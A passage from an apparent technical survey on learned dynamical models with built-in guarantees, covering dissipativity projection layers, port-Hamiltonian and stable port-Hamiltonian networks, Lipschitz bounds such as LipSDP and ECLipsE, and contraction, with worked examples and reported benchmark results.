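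Any system that satisfies these conditions is dissipative, because dV/dt then equals w − |ℓ + Wu|², which is at most w. (The paper's appendix prints a plus sign here, which would reverse the inequality.) Conversely, a dissipative system with a differentiable storage function satisfies the conditions for some ℓ and W. Okamoto and Kojima state this equivalence for reachable systems, in which some input can drive the state from the origin to any other state.

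For the mass, spring and damper with m = k = b = 1 and the velocity v as output, the earlier gain bound of 1 corresponds to V = q² + v², W = 1 and ℓ = −v. The unused supply is (u − v)², which is zero when the velocity equals the force. Under a sinusoidal force at the natural frequency, the velocity approaches the force over time, so the unused supply approaches zero.

### From the conditions to a projection

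For given V, h and ℓ, the conditions fix only the components of f and g along ∇V. A layer can therefore replace those components of the networks' outputs, as the Zubov layer does for f. Let P = I − ∇V∇V'/|∇V|² be the matrix that removes the component along ∇V, and let d = ∇V/|∇V|². The corrected functions are

f_d = Pf + d(h'Qh − |ℓ|²)

g_d = Pg + 2d(h'S − ℓ'√R)

Multiplying both by ∇V' recovers the first two conditions, because ∇V'P = 0 and ∇V'd = 1. Choosing W = √R loses no generality, since any other solution of W'W = R only rotates ℓ. Applying the layer twice has the same effect as applying it once, and every system that satisfies the conditions is the layer's output for some V and ℓ. The formulas are differentiable wherever ∇V is nonzero, so gradient descent can train f, g, h and ℓ through them.

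For the mass, spring and damper, the supply rate is uv − v², with V = (q² + v²)/2 and ℓ = 0. If the networks output f = (1.1, 0.3) and g = (0, 0.8) at q = 0 and v = 1, the layer returns f_d = (1.1, −1) and g_d = (0, 1). The true values are (1, −1) and (0, 1). The layer has corrected the friction and the effect of the force. The error in the first coordinate of f remains because it does not affect the energy at this state.

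The table shows three special cases. Each formula replaces the output of the network for f or g.

| Property | Supply rate | Corrected f | Corrected g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal stability | 0 | f − d max(0, ∇V'f) | g |
| L2 gain at most γ | γ²u'u − y'y | Pf − d(h'h + ℓ'ℓ) | Pg − 2γdℓ' |
| Exact energy balance | y'Qy + 2y'Su | Pf + d h'Qh | Pg + 2d h'S |

The first row is the Manek–Kolter layer with α = 0. A supply rate of zero would require ∇V'g = 0, but the layer leaves g unchanged, so it guarantees only that V does not rise when u = 0. The last row sets the loss ℓ to zero, so the stored energy changes by exactly the energy supplied. Okamoto and Kojima call this energy conservation, but the system may still have friction if the supply rate includes it.

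The layer has the same weakness at the equilibrium as Manek and Kolter's, because d is undefined where ∇V = 0. If the network in the example gives g = (0, 0.8) at every state, the corrected g is (0, 1) wherever q = 0 and (0, 0.8) wherever v = 0, however close the state is to the origin. When R is nonzero, g_d can grow without limit near the origin unless ℓ vanishes there. Okamoto and Kojima start every simulated run at x = 0, where the formula is undefined, and warn that the guarantee strictly holds only if the program prevents division by zero and numerical errors.

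For passivity, they also derive a version that changes the output as well as g. The second condition then requires h = g'∇V. If e = g'∇V − h is the mismatch, the closest pair that satisfies the condition is

g − ∇V e'/(1 + |∇V|²) and h + e/(1 + |∇V|²)

The denominator is never zero, which removes the problem for g. Their formula has 4 where this one has 1 because their passivity condition differs by a factor of two. They leave open which version trains best.

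### What the user must supply

The user chooses Q, S and R from knowledge of the plant. In theory, training can also find V, but Okamoto and Kojima list only f, g, h, ℓ and an auxiliary map as trained networks. For their fluid experiment, they say the user must design V, and they use |x|²/2. When the model's state is hidden, this choice is less restrictive than it sounds, because a change of coordinates can turn many storage functions with a single minimum into |x|²/2.

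They add two terms to the trajectory loss. The first penalises the distance between the functions before and after correction, which discourages the networks from producing components that the layer then discards. The second penalises the auxiliary map's error in reconstructing the state from the output. Without this second term, training tends to get stuck at h = 0, since the runs start at x = 0 with network weights close to zero.

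A wrong supply rate can exclude the true plant. Suppose the plant has damping b = 1 and the supply rate is uv − εv². With ε = 0.5, the plant satisfies the dissipation inequality, and a model with a trainable ℓ can learn the missing friction. An exact energy balance with ε = 0.5 would fix the friction at half its true value. With ε = 2, the plant violates even the inequality. Any model that satisfies the inequality then has a force-to-velocity gain of at most 1/2, so it underestimates the plant's response at the natural frequency by at least half, however much data it is trained on.

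It is easy to choose a gain bound that excludes the true system. Okamoto and Kojima list γ² = 2 as their bound. In their mass-spring-damper experiment, the output contains both position and velocity, and the true system's squared gain works out to 1/(2√3 − 3), or about 2.155. This exceeds the bound, but by too little to have much effect on accuracy.

### Accuracy with few and many recordings

In the mass-spring-damper experiment, the training inputs were rectangular waves lasting 100 time steps. The test inputs were new rectangular waves, steps and random walks. The table gives the root mean square error, averaged over five training runs, and the training time in hours for 1,000 signals on an A100 graphics processor.

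| Model | Rectangle, 100 signals | Step, 100 | Random, 100 | Rectangle, 1,000 signals | Step, 1,000 | Random, 1,000 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.250 | 0.205 | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 7.3 |
| Internally stable | 0.252 | 0.240 | 0.047 | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.009 | 11.6 |
| L2 gain | 0.194 | 0.225 | 0.068 | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.007 | 15.9 |
| Exact energy balance | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 25.6 |
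| Dissipative | 0.212 | 0.197 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.039 | 0.021 | 19.4 |

With 100 signals, the exact energy balance cut the error by between half and four-fifths. With 1,000 signals, it was no more accurate than the plain model and took 3.5 times as long to train. Its advantage with little data came partly from the true damping coefficient, which was included in the supply rate. The dissipative model was given the same coefficient but had to learn from the data whether any other energy was lost, and its error fell much less.

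Okamoto and Kojima report that only the exact energy balance with 100 signals was significantly better than the plain model. That difference would not be significant if the five runs per model were the observations. For rectangular waves, the printed means and standard deviations give a t statistic of about 2, too small for their corrected 5% level. They may have counted each test signal as a separate observation, which would overstate the evidence because results from the same trained model are not independent.

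The guarantee matters more for long inputs. When the step input lasted 1,000 time steps instead of 100, the plain model sometimes diverged, while the output of the dissipative model stayed bounded. The supply rate uv − v² is at most u²/4, so under a constant force the stored energy can rise at most linearly. This rules out exponential growth but not, by itself, a slow drift.

The second experiment used chains of two or three damped pendulums, with a torque on the first joint as input and only that joint's angle and velocity as outputs. The training signals again lasted 100 steps. In longer simulations, the plain and internally stable models sometimes began to diverge at about step 200, while the models with a gain bound or a dissipative supply rate stayed bounded. The internally stable model's divergence is consistent with its guarantee, which covers only zero input (u = 0).

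On test signals as long as the training signals, the constraints improved accuracy little, if at all. With two links and 100 rectangular training signals, the errors were 0.093 for the plain model, 0.105 for the dissipative model and 0.147 for the model with a gain bound. Across both chains, no significant improvement over the plain model exceeded 8%.

This experiment also shows that imposing a wrong energy balance can increase the error. The outputs show the friction in the first joint but not in the others, so the dissipation inequality holds while the exact balance does not. Okamoto and Kojima still trained a model that imposes the exact balance. With 100 signals and two links, its error on rectangular waves was 0.163, compared with 0.093 for the plain model. With 1,000 signals, both had an error of 0.038, probably because the hidden state gave the model enough freedom to fit these short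 signals despite the wrong balance.

In the third experiment, the model predicted flow past a cylinder. The inputs were velocities at 16 upstream positions, and the outputs were velocities at 16 downstream positions. The dissipative model had a gain bound with γ² = 2. Dissipativity did not clearly reduce the error on triangular waves like those in training.

| Training signals | Plain | Internally stable | Gain bound |
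|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.154 | 0.129 | 0.176 |
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.217 | 0.117 |
| 200 | 0.098 | 0.017 | 0.090 |

Only the internally stable model with 200 signals was significantly better than the plain one. In longer simulations with clipped waves, the model with the gain bound was more accurate than the plain model. The error began to rise after eight seconds, the length of the training signals. A gain bound limits the total size of the output, but it does not determine the positions of the vortices behind the cylinder.

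### Port-Hamiltonian models

A port-Hamiltonian model has an energy balance from the start and needs no correction. It has the form

dx/dt = (J(x) − R(x))∇H(x) + G(x)u,  y = G(x)'∇H(x)

The Hamiltonian H is the stored energy. The matrix J is skew-symmetric, meaning J' = −J, and describes how energy moves between parts of the system without loss. The symmetric, positive semidefinite matrix R describes friction and other losses, and is unrelated to the R in the supply rate. G describes where the input acts. The energy balance takes two lines:

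dH/dt = ∇H'J∇H − ∇H'R∇H + ∇H'Gu

= −∇H'R∇H + y'u ≤ u'y

The J term vanishes because J is skew-symmetric, so z'Jz = 0 for every vector z. In the notation of the KYP conditions, H is the storage function, |ℓ|² = ∇H'R∇H, and the second condition follows from the model's definition of y.

For the mass, spring and damper, let the state be the position q and the momentum p = mv. Then H = kq²/2 + p²/(2m) and ∇H = (kq, v). With

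J = [0 1; −1 0],  R = [0 0; 0 b],  G = [0; 1]

the model gives dq/dt = v and dp/dt = −kq − bv + u, and its output is the velocity.

A learned model of this kind represents H with a network and the matrices with either networks or trainable constants. A network for J outputs the n(n−1)/2 entries above the diagonal, and the entries below are their negatives. A network for R outputs a lower triangular matrix L, and setting R = LL' makes R positive semidefinite for any weights.

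### Why passivity does not ensure convergence

The port-Hamiltonian form alone does not guarantee passivity. *Kernel-based identification of nonlinear port-Hamiltonian systems* (2026) notes that the form gives passivity if H is bounded from below, and otherwise only cyclo-passivity, which limits the energy balance over closed cycles of the state. For example, H = −x²/2 with J = 0 and R = G = 1 gives dx/dt = x + u. With u = 0, any nonzero state grows exponentially while H falls without limit, so the system can supply unlimited energy. A model that learns H with an unconstrained network can behave this way.

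A passive system may also fail to converge. If R = 0, the energy of the undriven system stays constant, so a mass on a spring, for example, oscillates forever. If R is only positive semidefinite, friction may not damp some motions. For example, two masses on separate springs with a single damper between them can swing together without stretching the damper if they have the same natural frequency. If the frequencies differ, the damper eventually stops every motion. Finally, if H has several minima, the state can settle in different places.

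### Stable port-Hamiltonian networks

Roth, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, remove these possibilities by making H convex and R positive definite. They start from an input-convex network N(x), like the one Manek and Kolter use, and subtract its tangent plane at the chosen equilibrium x₀:

H(x) = N(x) − N(x₀) − ∇N(x₀)'(x − x₀) + ε|x − x₀|²

A convex function never lies below its tangent plane, so H is positive everywhere except at x₀, and its gradient vanishes only there. The energy of the undriven system therefore falls at every other state, and all trajectories converge to x₀. If R is only positive semidefinite, the equilibrium is still stable and all trajectories stay bounded, but they may not converge. Roth and colleagues consider failure to converge unlikely unless R vanishes over a large region. The two-mass example is consistent with this,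 since its trajectories fail to converge only if the frequencies match exactly. The formula for dx/dt does not divide by ∇H, so it stays well defined at the equilibrium, where ∇H is zero.

They say that the ε term can be left out in practice, provided that a check after training confirms that H has positive curvature at x₀. That is enough for the undriven system but not for bounded inputs. Take H = √(1 + x²) − 1 with J = 0 and R = G = 1, which gives

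dx/dt = −x/√(1 + x²) + u

This system is passive, and without input it always converges to zero. But the restoring term never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so a constant input of 2 drives the state to infinity. The same can happen with an input-convex network of softplus units, log(1 + e^z), because its slope is also bounded. Adding the ε term makes the slope grow at least in proportion to the distance from x₀. Then, if R and G are constant and R is positive definite, any bounded input produces a bounded state.

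### Results on tanks, food and metal printing

Roth and colleagues compare their model with a plain neural ODE and with a port-Hamiltonian model in which H is an unconstrained network. The second comparison separates the effect of convexity from that of the port-Hamiltonian form.

One test used measurements from two water tanks, one above the other. A pump fills the upper tank, which drains into the lower one, and a sensor measures the water level in the lower tank. One recording was used for training and another for testing, each with 1,024 samples. Over 20 training runs per model, the stable models had lower average errors than both alternatives on both recordings and varied less between runs.

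When the simulated pump then stayed off for 400 seconds, the tank drained in the stable models with equilibrium fixed at zero, as their stability guarantee requires. Other stable models learned the equilibrium from data and placed it between −0.196 V and 0.432 V on the sensor's scale, close to the correct value. Some of the unconstrained models predicted oscillating water levels. In another simulation, the pump voltage rose slowly from 1 V to 8 V. The real tank overflows at a sensor reading of 10 V, and the stable models reproduced this limit for pump voltages up to about 7 V. The stability guarantee does not enforce this limit, so the models must have learned it from an overflow in the training recording.

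In a second application, the models predicted two temperatures inside a chicken breast from the oven temperature. They learned from two simulated recordings of 280 samples. The researchers added up to three hidden states. The stable models tended to improve with more states, while the other two types tended to get worse and often became unstable. Extra states make a model more flexible but also enlarge the region without data, where an unconstrained vector field can behave arbitrarily.

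The largest test modeled the temperature field in metal 3D printing, compressed to 40 numbers. The models were trained on two of 25 simulated runs. The stable model's error peaked below 30 K and then fell as the metal cooled, while the other two models' errors grew rapidly. The test suits the stable model because the metal cools to a known temperature, and the model has that correct final state built in.

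In all three applications, the port-Hamiltonian models without convexity had similar problems to the plain neural ODEs. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from the single stable equilibrium and less from the energy balance. *Nonlinear port-Hamiltonian system identification from input-state-output data (ISO-pHNN)* (2025) also reports that the port-Hamiltonian form had a modest effect, generally not reducing accuracy and sometimes improving it.

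The tank example also shows that the passivity guarantee is limited to the output G'∇H, which may not be what the sensor measures. Here the sensor measures water level, and the product of pump voltage and water level is not a power. The model's energy balance does not directly constrain that product.

### Several equilibria

A convex H has only one minimum, so these models cannot represent a buckled beam that can rest in either of two positions. Heilig, Püttschneider and colleagues (2026), in *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks for Systems with Multiple Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, demonstrate the problem on a Duffing oscillator with energy

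H = p²/2 + (q² − 1)²/4

and friction coefficient 0.1. The system can come to rest at q = 1 or q = −1, but the model of Roth and colleagues learned only one of these equilibria.

Heilig and colleagues instead multiply several functions H₁, H₂, …, each built from a convex network as above and equal to zero at one of the desired equilibria. The product is zero at all the desired equilibria and positive elsewhere. Each desired equilibrium is stable, and asymptotically stable if R is positive definite. There must be at least one other equilibrium between them, like the upright position between the two buckled shapes of a beam. If R is positive definite and there are finitely many such extra equilibria, all unstable and with no eigenvalue on the imaginary axis, then almost every trajectory converges to a desired equilibrium.

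The table gives the root mean square error of dx/dt on test data, averaged over ten training runs.

| System | Plain neural ODE | Single equilibrium | Several equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | 0.0039 | 0.0883 | 0.0009 |
| Asymmetric Duffing oscillator | 0.0065 | 0.0640 | 0.0034 |
| Pendulum above four magnets | 0.0152 | 0.0842 | 0.0248 |

With the wrong number of equilibria, the error was at least 20 times the plain model's on the first system and five to ten times on the other two. The new model did best on both oscillators but worse than the plain model on the pendulum. The first oscillator suits it perfectly because (q² − 1)²/4 is the product of (q − 1)²/2 and (q + 1)²/2. Training also started with the right number of equilibria, near their true positions, which is information an engineer may not have.

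The product form is also limited because it gives all the desired equilibria the same energy, zero. If J has the fixed form for mechanical systems, so that H is the physical energy, the model cannot give these equilibria different physical energies. *Structure- and Stability-Preserving Learning of Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nghiem, 2026) also drops convexity and uses information about the stable equilibria during training. In two numerical experiments, its model was more accurate than a baseline.

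### A bounded region instead of a chosen equilibrium

Betteti and Laurenti (2026), in *Hybrid Energy-Based Models for Physical AI*, do not specify the equilibria at all. They guarantee that every trajectory approaches a ball around the origin and cannot leave it once inside, much as Tang and colleagues do with an ellipsoid for chaotic systems. In its simplest form, with one hidden layer, the model is

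dx/dt = −x + Aσ(A'x)

where A is a trainable matrix and σ is the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The second term is a weighted average of the columns of A, so its length is at most the length r of the longest column. It follows that

x'(dx/dt) ≤ −|x|² + r|x|

which is negative whenever |x| > r. Outside the ball the state moves inwards, while inside it the energy can have many minima. Deeper layers can use unbounded activations, because they receive only the bounded output of the first. The published proof also assumes that a bounded activation has bounded derivatives. That is false in general but true for softmax.

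The port-Hamiltonian version multiplies the right side by a learned matrix M(x) whose symmetric part is positive definite. M corresponds to R − J, so it adds state-dependent friction and lossless circulation. The radius grows from r to (q_max/q_min)r, where q_max is the largest norm of M and q_min is the smallest value of x'Mx/|x|² over all states. The energy still falls along every trajectory, so the model can settle at one of several equilibria but cannot sustain a limit cycle.

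Betteti and Laurenti tested the model on two systems with two states each, one with several energy minima and one with a ring of near-minimal energy. They sampled 2,000 starting points with each state between −2 and 2. The test losses were 0.002 and 0.042, and the learned energies had the right shape. Betteti and Laurenti did not compare these results with another model. In both systems M is symmetric, so J is zero and the experiments do not test circulation.

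They also consider the radius too computationally demanding to calculate, so they estimate it from states in the sampled square. This estimate is smaller than the guaranteed radius, so it does not show where trajectories from outside the square end up. With a single softmax layer, the longest column of A immediately gives a valid r. Bounding M over the whole plane is the difficult part. The model has no inputs, which the researchers leave to future work.

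### Comparing the two ways

For passive systems, the projection and the port-Hamiltonian form describe the same set of models wherever ∇V is nonzero. If ∇V'f ≤ 0 and y = g'∇V, one can take H = V, G = g and

J = (Pf ∇V' − ∇V (Pf)')/|∇V|²,  R = −(∇V'f/|∇V|²) I

and substitution gives back f. The practical restrictions come from the choice of networks, such as a convex H or constant matrices, and from what happens where ∇V is zero.

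The projection handles supply rates other than passivity more directly, since the user only has to change Q, S and R. A port-Hamiltonian model can also guarantee a gain bound, for example if its dissipation matrix is R = εGG' + LL'. Then dH/dt ≤ u'y − εy'y, and the L2 gain is at most 1/ε. For the mass, spring and damper, this bound is 1/b. It again applies to the output G'∇H, whereas the projection can use any measured output, as long as the real system is dissipative with respect to the chosen supply rate for that output.

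The two approaches also require different knowledge. A projection needs numbers, such as a damping coefficient or a gain, and the experiments above used a storage function chosen in advance. A port-Hamiltonian model can learn the amount of friction, but it usually needs some knowledge of the structure. *PHAST* (2026), which presents another port-Hamiltonian architecture, notes that earlier work largely assumed known structure. For example, Roth and colleagues fixed J in advance for the tanks. Stable port-Hamiltonian models also need the number of equilibria, and either their positions or enough data to locate them.

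Training with the ISO-pHNN method requires the rate of change of the state, which sensors rarely measure and which is noisy when computed from recordings. Okamoto and Kojima train on inputs and outputs alone. Roth and colleagues did the same for the tanks by simulating trajectories, which takes more computation.

In Okamoto and Kojima's three experiments, the dissipative projection took between 1.7 and 2.8 times as long to train as a plain model. Comparable times for port-Hamiltonian models are harder to find. Heilig and colleagues report that their model reached a plain neural ODE's final loss in 1.8 to 8.5 times fewer optimisation steps, but each step may take longer because the vector field contains the gradient of a network. Fully state-dependent J and R require n² network outputs, or 1,600 for the 40-state printing model, for which Roth and colleagues used constant matrices.

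Convexity can make training easier. In an unconstrained model, a small change in the weights can move a trajectory from one region of attraction to another, which causes very large gradients. A model with a single equilibrium has no boundaries between regions of attraction. Roth and colleagues found that their model trained well in cases where neural ODEs needed regularisation or a cap on the size of the gradients.

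## Lipschitz bounds and contraction

Two runs of a dissipative model under the same input can end far apart, as they can for the oscillator with a cubic spring. Bounding the distance between runs requires an incremental property. The simplest is a Lipschitz constant, which a program can bound from the network's weights. A Lipschitz bound does not guarantee stability on its own, but it proves contraction when combined with a strong enough decay term. A tighter bound reduces the amount of decay required.

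### The product of the layer norms

Consider a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where the activation φ acts on each unit separately and has slopes between −1 and 1. A matrix W stretches distances by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, which is its largest singular value, and the activation does not stretch them at all. The product ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ is therefore a valid Lipschitz constant, and a deeper network contributes one factor per layer. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call it arguably the most popular bound for large networks. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard.

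The product of the layers' spectral norms can overestimate the Lipschitz constant by any factor. Let W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10), with ReLU units. The product is 100, but each input passes through one large weight and one small one, so the true constant is 1. The product allows for the worst case, in which both layers stretch most in the same direction. This would happen here if the function between the layers swapped the two units, since a swap also has Lipschitz constant 1. An activation that acts on each unit separately cannot swap them, and a tighter bound has to use that fact.

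### A quadratic constraint for each unit

Suppose that the slope between any two points on the graph of φ lies between α and β. For ReLU, tanh and sigmoid units, α = 0 and β = 1 are valid choices. If the input to a unit changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δφ between αΔz and βΔz. The differences Δφ − αΔz and βΔz − Δφ then never have opposite signs, so

(Δφ − αΔz)(βΔz − Δφ) ≥ 0

For α = 0 and β = 1 this becomes Δφ(Δz − Δφ) ≥ 0. The inequality holds for every pair of inputs, whatever the biases. It also survives multiplication by a non-negative number tᵢ, called a multiplier, and addition over all units:

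Σ tᵢ Δφᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δφᵢ) ≥ 0

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, used such constraints in a method called LipSDP. In the network above, Δz = W₁Δx and the output changes by Δy = W₂Δφ. Suppose that some multipliers and some number ρ satisfy

|W₂Δφ|² − ρ|Δx|² + 2 Σ tᵢ Δφᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δφᵢ) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δx and Δφ. Since the sum is never negative for the real network, |Δy|² is at most ρ|Δx|², and √ρ is a Lipschitz constant. The left side is a quadratic function of Δx and Δφ, so the condition amounts to a linear matrix inequality in ρ and T = diag(t₁, …, tₙ):

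[ −ρI, W₁'T ; TW₁, W₂'W₂ − 2T ] ⪯ 0

where ⪯ 0 means negative semidefinite. A semidefinite programming solver finds the smallest ρ. In a deeper network, each layer adds its own multipliers and its own rows and columns to the matrix.

For the diagonal example, T = diag(0.01, 100) gives ρ = 1, which is exact. The activation's slope limits can also affect how tight the product bound is. For the function ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1), the product bound is √2 · √2 = 2. With both multipliers equal to 1, the matrix inequality gives 1, which is the function's slope between −1 and 1. If absolute values replaced the ReLU units, that slope would be 2 and the product bound would be exact.

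Fazlyab and colleagues also describe a version with additional multipliers for pairs of units, which they consider the most accurate. This version is invalid because it assumes that the difference between two units' responses obeys the slope limits too, which can fail when the units operate on different parts of the activation's graph. For ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1), it would accept every positive number as a Lipschitz constant. The version with one multiplier per unit, which Syed and Hu use, does not have this problem.

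### Bounds for larger networks

With one multiplier per unit, Fazlyab and colleagues took 5 seconds to bound the Lipschitz constant of a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units, and 12 minutes for one with 3,000. They also handled 50,000 units in 500 layers in about 12 minutes by splitting the network into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of a product bound.

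Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so most blocks of the large matrix are zero. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, use this pattern to replace the large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes EP-LipSDP, which reformulates the problem as an optimisation over eigenvalues and also preserves the best bound.

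ECLipsE-Fast does without a solver. It works through the layers in order, starting from M₁ = I, and computes

Λₖ = I / ‖WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖ'‖

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Λₖ − ΛₖWₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖ'Λₖ

The matrix Λₖ contains the multipliers for layer k, and M carries the effect of the earlier layers forward. If W is the weight matrix of the output layer and M the last matrix in the sequence, the bound is the square root of ‖WM⁻¹W'‖. All units in a layer share one multiplier, which can make the bound much less accurate. For the diagonal example, the bound is 70.7.

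Syed and Hu derive several alternatives that require similar amounts of computation. One of them, ECLipsE-GC, uses Gershgorin's theorem to choose a separate multiplier for each unit and gives a bound of exactly 1 for the diagonal example. The gains on their test networks were smaller. On four three-layer classifiers of handwritten digits, the best alternative lowered the bound by 3% to 8%. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 units, ECLipsE-GC lowered it from 74.57 to 67.64, while a rescaled version raised it to 91.33. Since nobody knows in advance which formula will give the smallest bound, Syed and Hu suggest computing them all and keeping the smallest result.

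All these bounds cover every input, including states that a machine never reaches. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes smaller bounds by restricting the input to a region. For a neural ODE, a regional bound is useful only while trajectories stay in the region.

### One-sided Lipschitz constants

The e^(LT) bound is often loose because L ignores whether the velocities push two states together or apart. The one-sided Lipschitz constant keeps this information. It is the smallest number μ such that

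(x − y)'(f(x) − f(y)) ≤ μ|x − y|² for all x and y

When x and y are two trajectories, the left side is half the rate of change of |x − y|². The distance between them therefore grows by at most a factor of e^(μt), and it shrinks if μ is negative. The earlier equations dx/dt = −5x and dx/dt = 5x have the same L, but μ is −5 for the first and 5 for the second. In general, μ lies between −L and L. If f has the Jacobian J, μ is the largest eigenvalue of (J + J')/2 over all states. For a single matrix, this quantity is called the logarithmic norm. Germund Dahlquist introduced it in 1958 to bound the errors of numerical solutions, according to *The logarithmic norm. History and modern theory* (Söderlind, 2006).

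If μ is at most −c for some positive c, the system contracts, and the effect of model errors stays bounded. Let the model f̂ contract at rate c, and let it differ from the plant's vector field f by at most ε at every state on the plant's trajectory. The difference between their velocities is

f̂(x̂) − f(x) = [f̂(x̂) − f̂(x)] + [f̂(x) − f(x)]

The first bracket reduces the distance δ between the trajectories at a rate of at least cδ, and the second increases it at a rate of at most ε. Solving dδ/dt ≤ ε − cδ gives

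δ(t) ≤ e^(−ct) δ(0) + (ε/c)(1 − e^(−ct))

If both start from the same state, the error never exceeds ε/c. With ε = 0.01 and c = 2, this limit is 0.005, whereas the general bound for L = 2 was about 110 after five seconds.

The model's weights determine c, and ε matters only at states that the plant visits. Recordings contain such states, but they cannot rule out that the plant will later visit states where the model is less accurate, so a guarantee "for all time" depends on an assumption about ε.

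Contraction at rate c also bounds the effect of inputs. Suppose a change of size d in the input changes the velocity by at most ℓd. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (Davydov and Bullo, 2024) gives a bound of ℓd/c on the distance between two runs that start from the same state and whose inputs never differ by more than d. If the input changes slowly, the state follows the moving equilibrium with an eventual lag of at most ℓ/c² times the input's rate of change.

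For systems that do not contract everywhere, *Sensitivity of ODE Solutions and Quantities of Interest* (2024) evaluates a local version of μ along the computed trajectory. The resulting error bound can grow along some parts of the trajectory and shrink along others.

### Stable eigenvalues and temporary growth

A stable system can have a positive one-sided constant. Take dx/dt = Ax with

A = [−1, 10; 0, −1]

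Both eigenvalues are −1, so every trajectory converges to the origin. However, (A + A')/2 has eigenvalues 4 and −6, so μ = +4. The distance between two trajectories can initially grow at this rate, because a difference in x₂ feeds into x₁ with a coefficient of 10. The distance can reach about 3.7 times its starting value, at 0.98 seconds, before it decays. The bound e^(4t) allows a factor of 50 by then. As *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?* (2022) explains, μ gives the initial growth rate, while the eigenvalues determine the long-run behaviour.

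A different measure of distance removes the temporary growth. In the coordinates z = (x₁, 10x₂), the system becomes

dz₁/dt = −z₁ + z₂,  dz₂/dt = −z₂

and the one-sided constant is −0.5. The distance in z therefore shrinks from the start, at a rate of at least c = 0.5. This is the same as using the weighted norm √(x'Px) with P = diag(1, 100). Every stable linear system has a weighted norm in which it contracts.

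However, the weighting increases the error bound. *Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction* (2022) gives the general rule, which multiplies the bound by the condition number of the change of coordinates. Here that number is 10, because the change stretches x₂ tenfold and leaves x₁ unchanged, so the bound becomes 10ε/0.5 = 20ε. A constant error in the vector field can shift the equilibrium by 10.1ε, about half the bound. Increasing the weight from 10 to 50 would raise c to 0.9 but also raise the bound to 56ε.

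In nonlinear systems, the weighting may have to vary with the state. A contraction metric is a positive definite matrix M(x), bounded above and below, that satisfies

MJ + J'M + dM/dt ⪯ −2cM

at every state, where dM/dt is the rate of change of M along the trajectory.

### A decay term plus a Lipschitz network

Lipschitz bounds lead directly to contraction if the model has the form

f(x) = −γx + φ(x)

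where φ is now a whole network with Lipschitz constant L_φ. The one-sided constant of f is at most L_φ − γ, so any γ above L_φ makes the model contract. If a loose method puts L_φ at 100 when it is really 1, the designer has to use far more decay than necessary.

Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, prove that a Lipschitz vector field has μ ≤ 0 in the 1-norm (the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates) or the ∞-norm (the largest absolute value) exactly when it has this form, −γx + φ(x), for some φ with Lipschitz constant at most γ in the same norm. Given a vector field f with μ ≤ 0, they set φ(x) = f(x) + γx, with γ large enough that the Jacobian of φ has no negative diagonal entries. In these norms, μ differs from the matrix norm only in using the signed diagonal entries instead of their absolute values, so the two are equal for the Jacobian of φ. The Lipschitz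 constant of φ is therefore μ(f) + γ, which is at most γ.

Learning a contracting model thus reduces to learning a Lipschitz map. During training, the program computes an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of φ from its weights and uses this bound as γ, so every setting of the weights gives a valid model. For matrices of size d, computing the bound takes on the order of d² operations, compared with about d³ for the product of spectral norms and d^3.5 for semidefinite programming.

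The theorem covers only weak contraction, μ ≤ 0, under which distances between trajectories never grow but may not shrink. A model error of size ε can then accumulate to a trajectory error of εt after time t. Adding −cx to the model, with c > 0, makes it contract at rate c, which restores the ε/c bound.

The equivalence fails for weak contraction in the Euclidean norm. An undamped mass on a spring with m = k = 1 keeps the distances between trajectories constant, but no finite γ puts it into the required form. If a vector field contracts at a positive rate c, γ = L²/(2c) is large enough. A slowly contracting system therefore needs a large γ and a φ that almost cancels it, which may be hard to learn accurately.

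Many ordinary machines also do not contract in the 1-norm or the ∞-norm. Kuang and Lin show that a diagonalisable linear system with two states contracts weakly in some weighted version of these norms only if the imaginary parts of its eigenvalues are no larger in magnitude than the real parts. For the mass, spring and damper with m = k = 1, this requires a damping of at least √2, so the standard example with b = 1 does not contract even weakly in any weighted version of these norms. This is also why the Gershgorin penalty failed on this system, since it is zero only if μ is at most −ε in the ∞-norm.

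Kuang and Lin tested the method on two small problems. In one, a model with two states learned a flow from 20 random pairs of start and end points. In the other, a model used 100 pairs of states, two time units apart, to learn how opinions evolve in a network of four people. They plotted the results but gave no numerical errors. The learned opinion model converged to the origin, as the original system does.

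### Contracting models of robot motion

Contraction suits robots that learn a movement from demonstrations. If something pushes the arm off its path, the arm should return to the demonstrated movement instead of merely reaching the same final position. Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems*, introduced a model of this kind, NCDS. A network outputs a matrix N(x), from which they form

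Ĵ(x) = −(N(x)'N(x) + εI)

Here ε is a small constant. This matrix is symmetric and negative definite for any weights. They use it as the Jacobian of the vector field and integrate it along the straight line from a reference state x₀ to x:

f(x) = f(x₀) + ∫₀¹ Ĵ(x₀ + s(x − x₀))(x − x₀) ds

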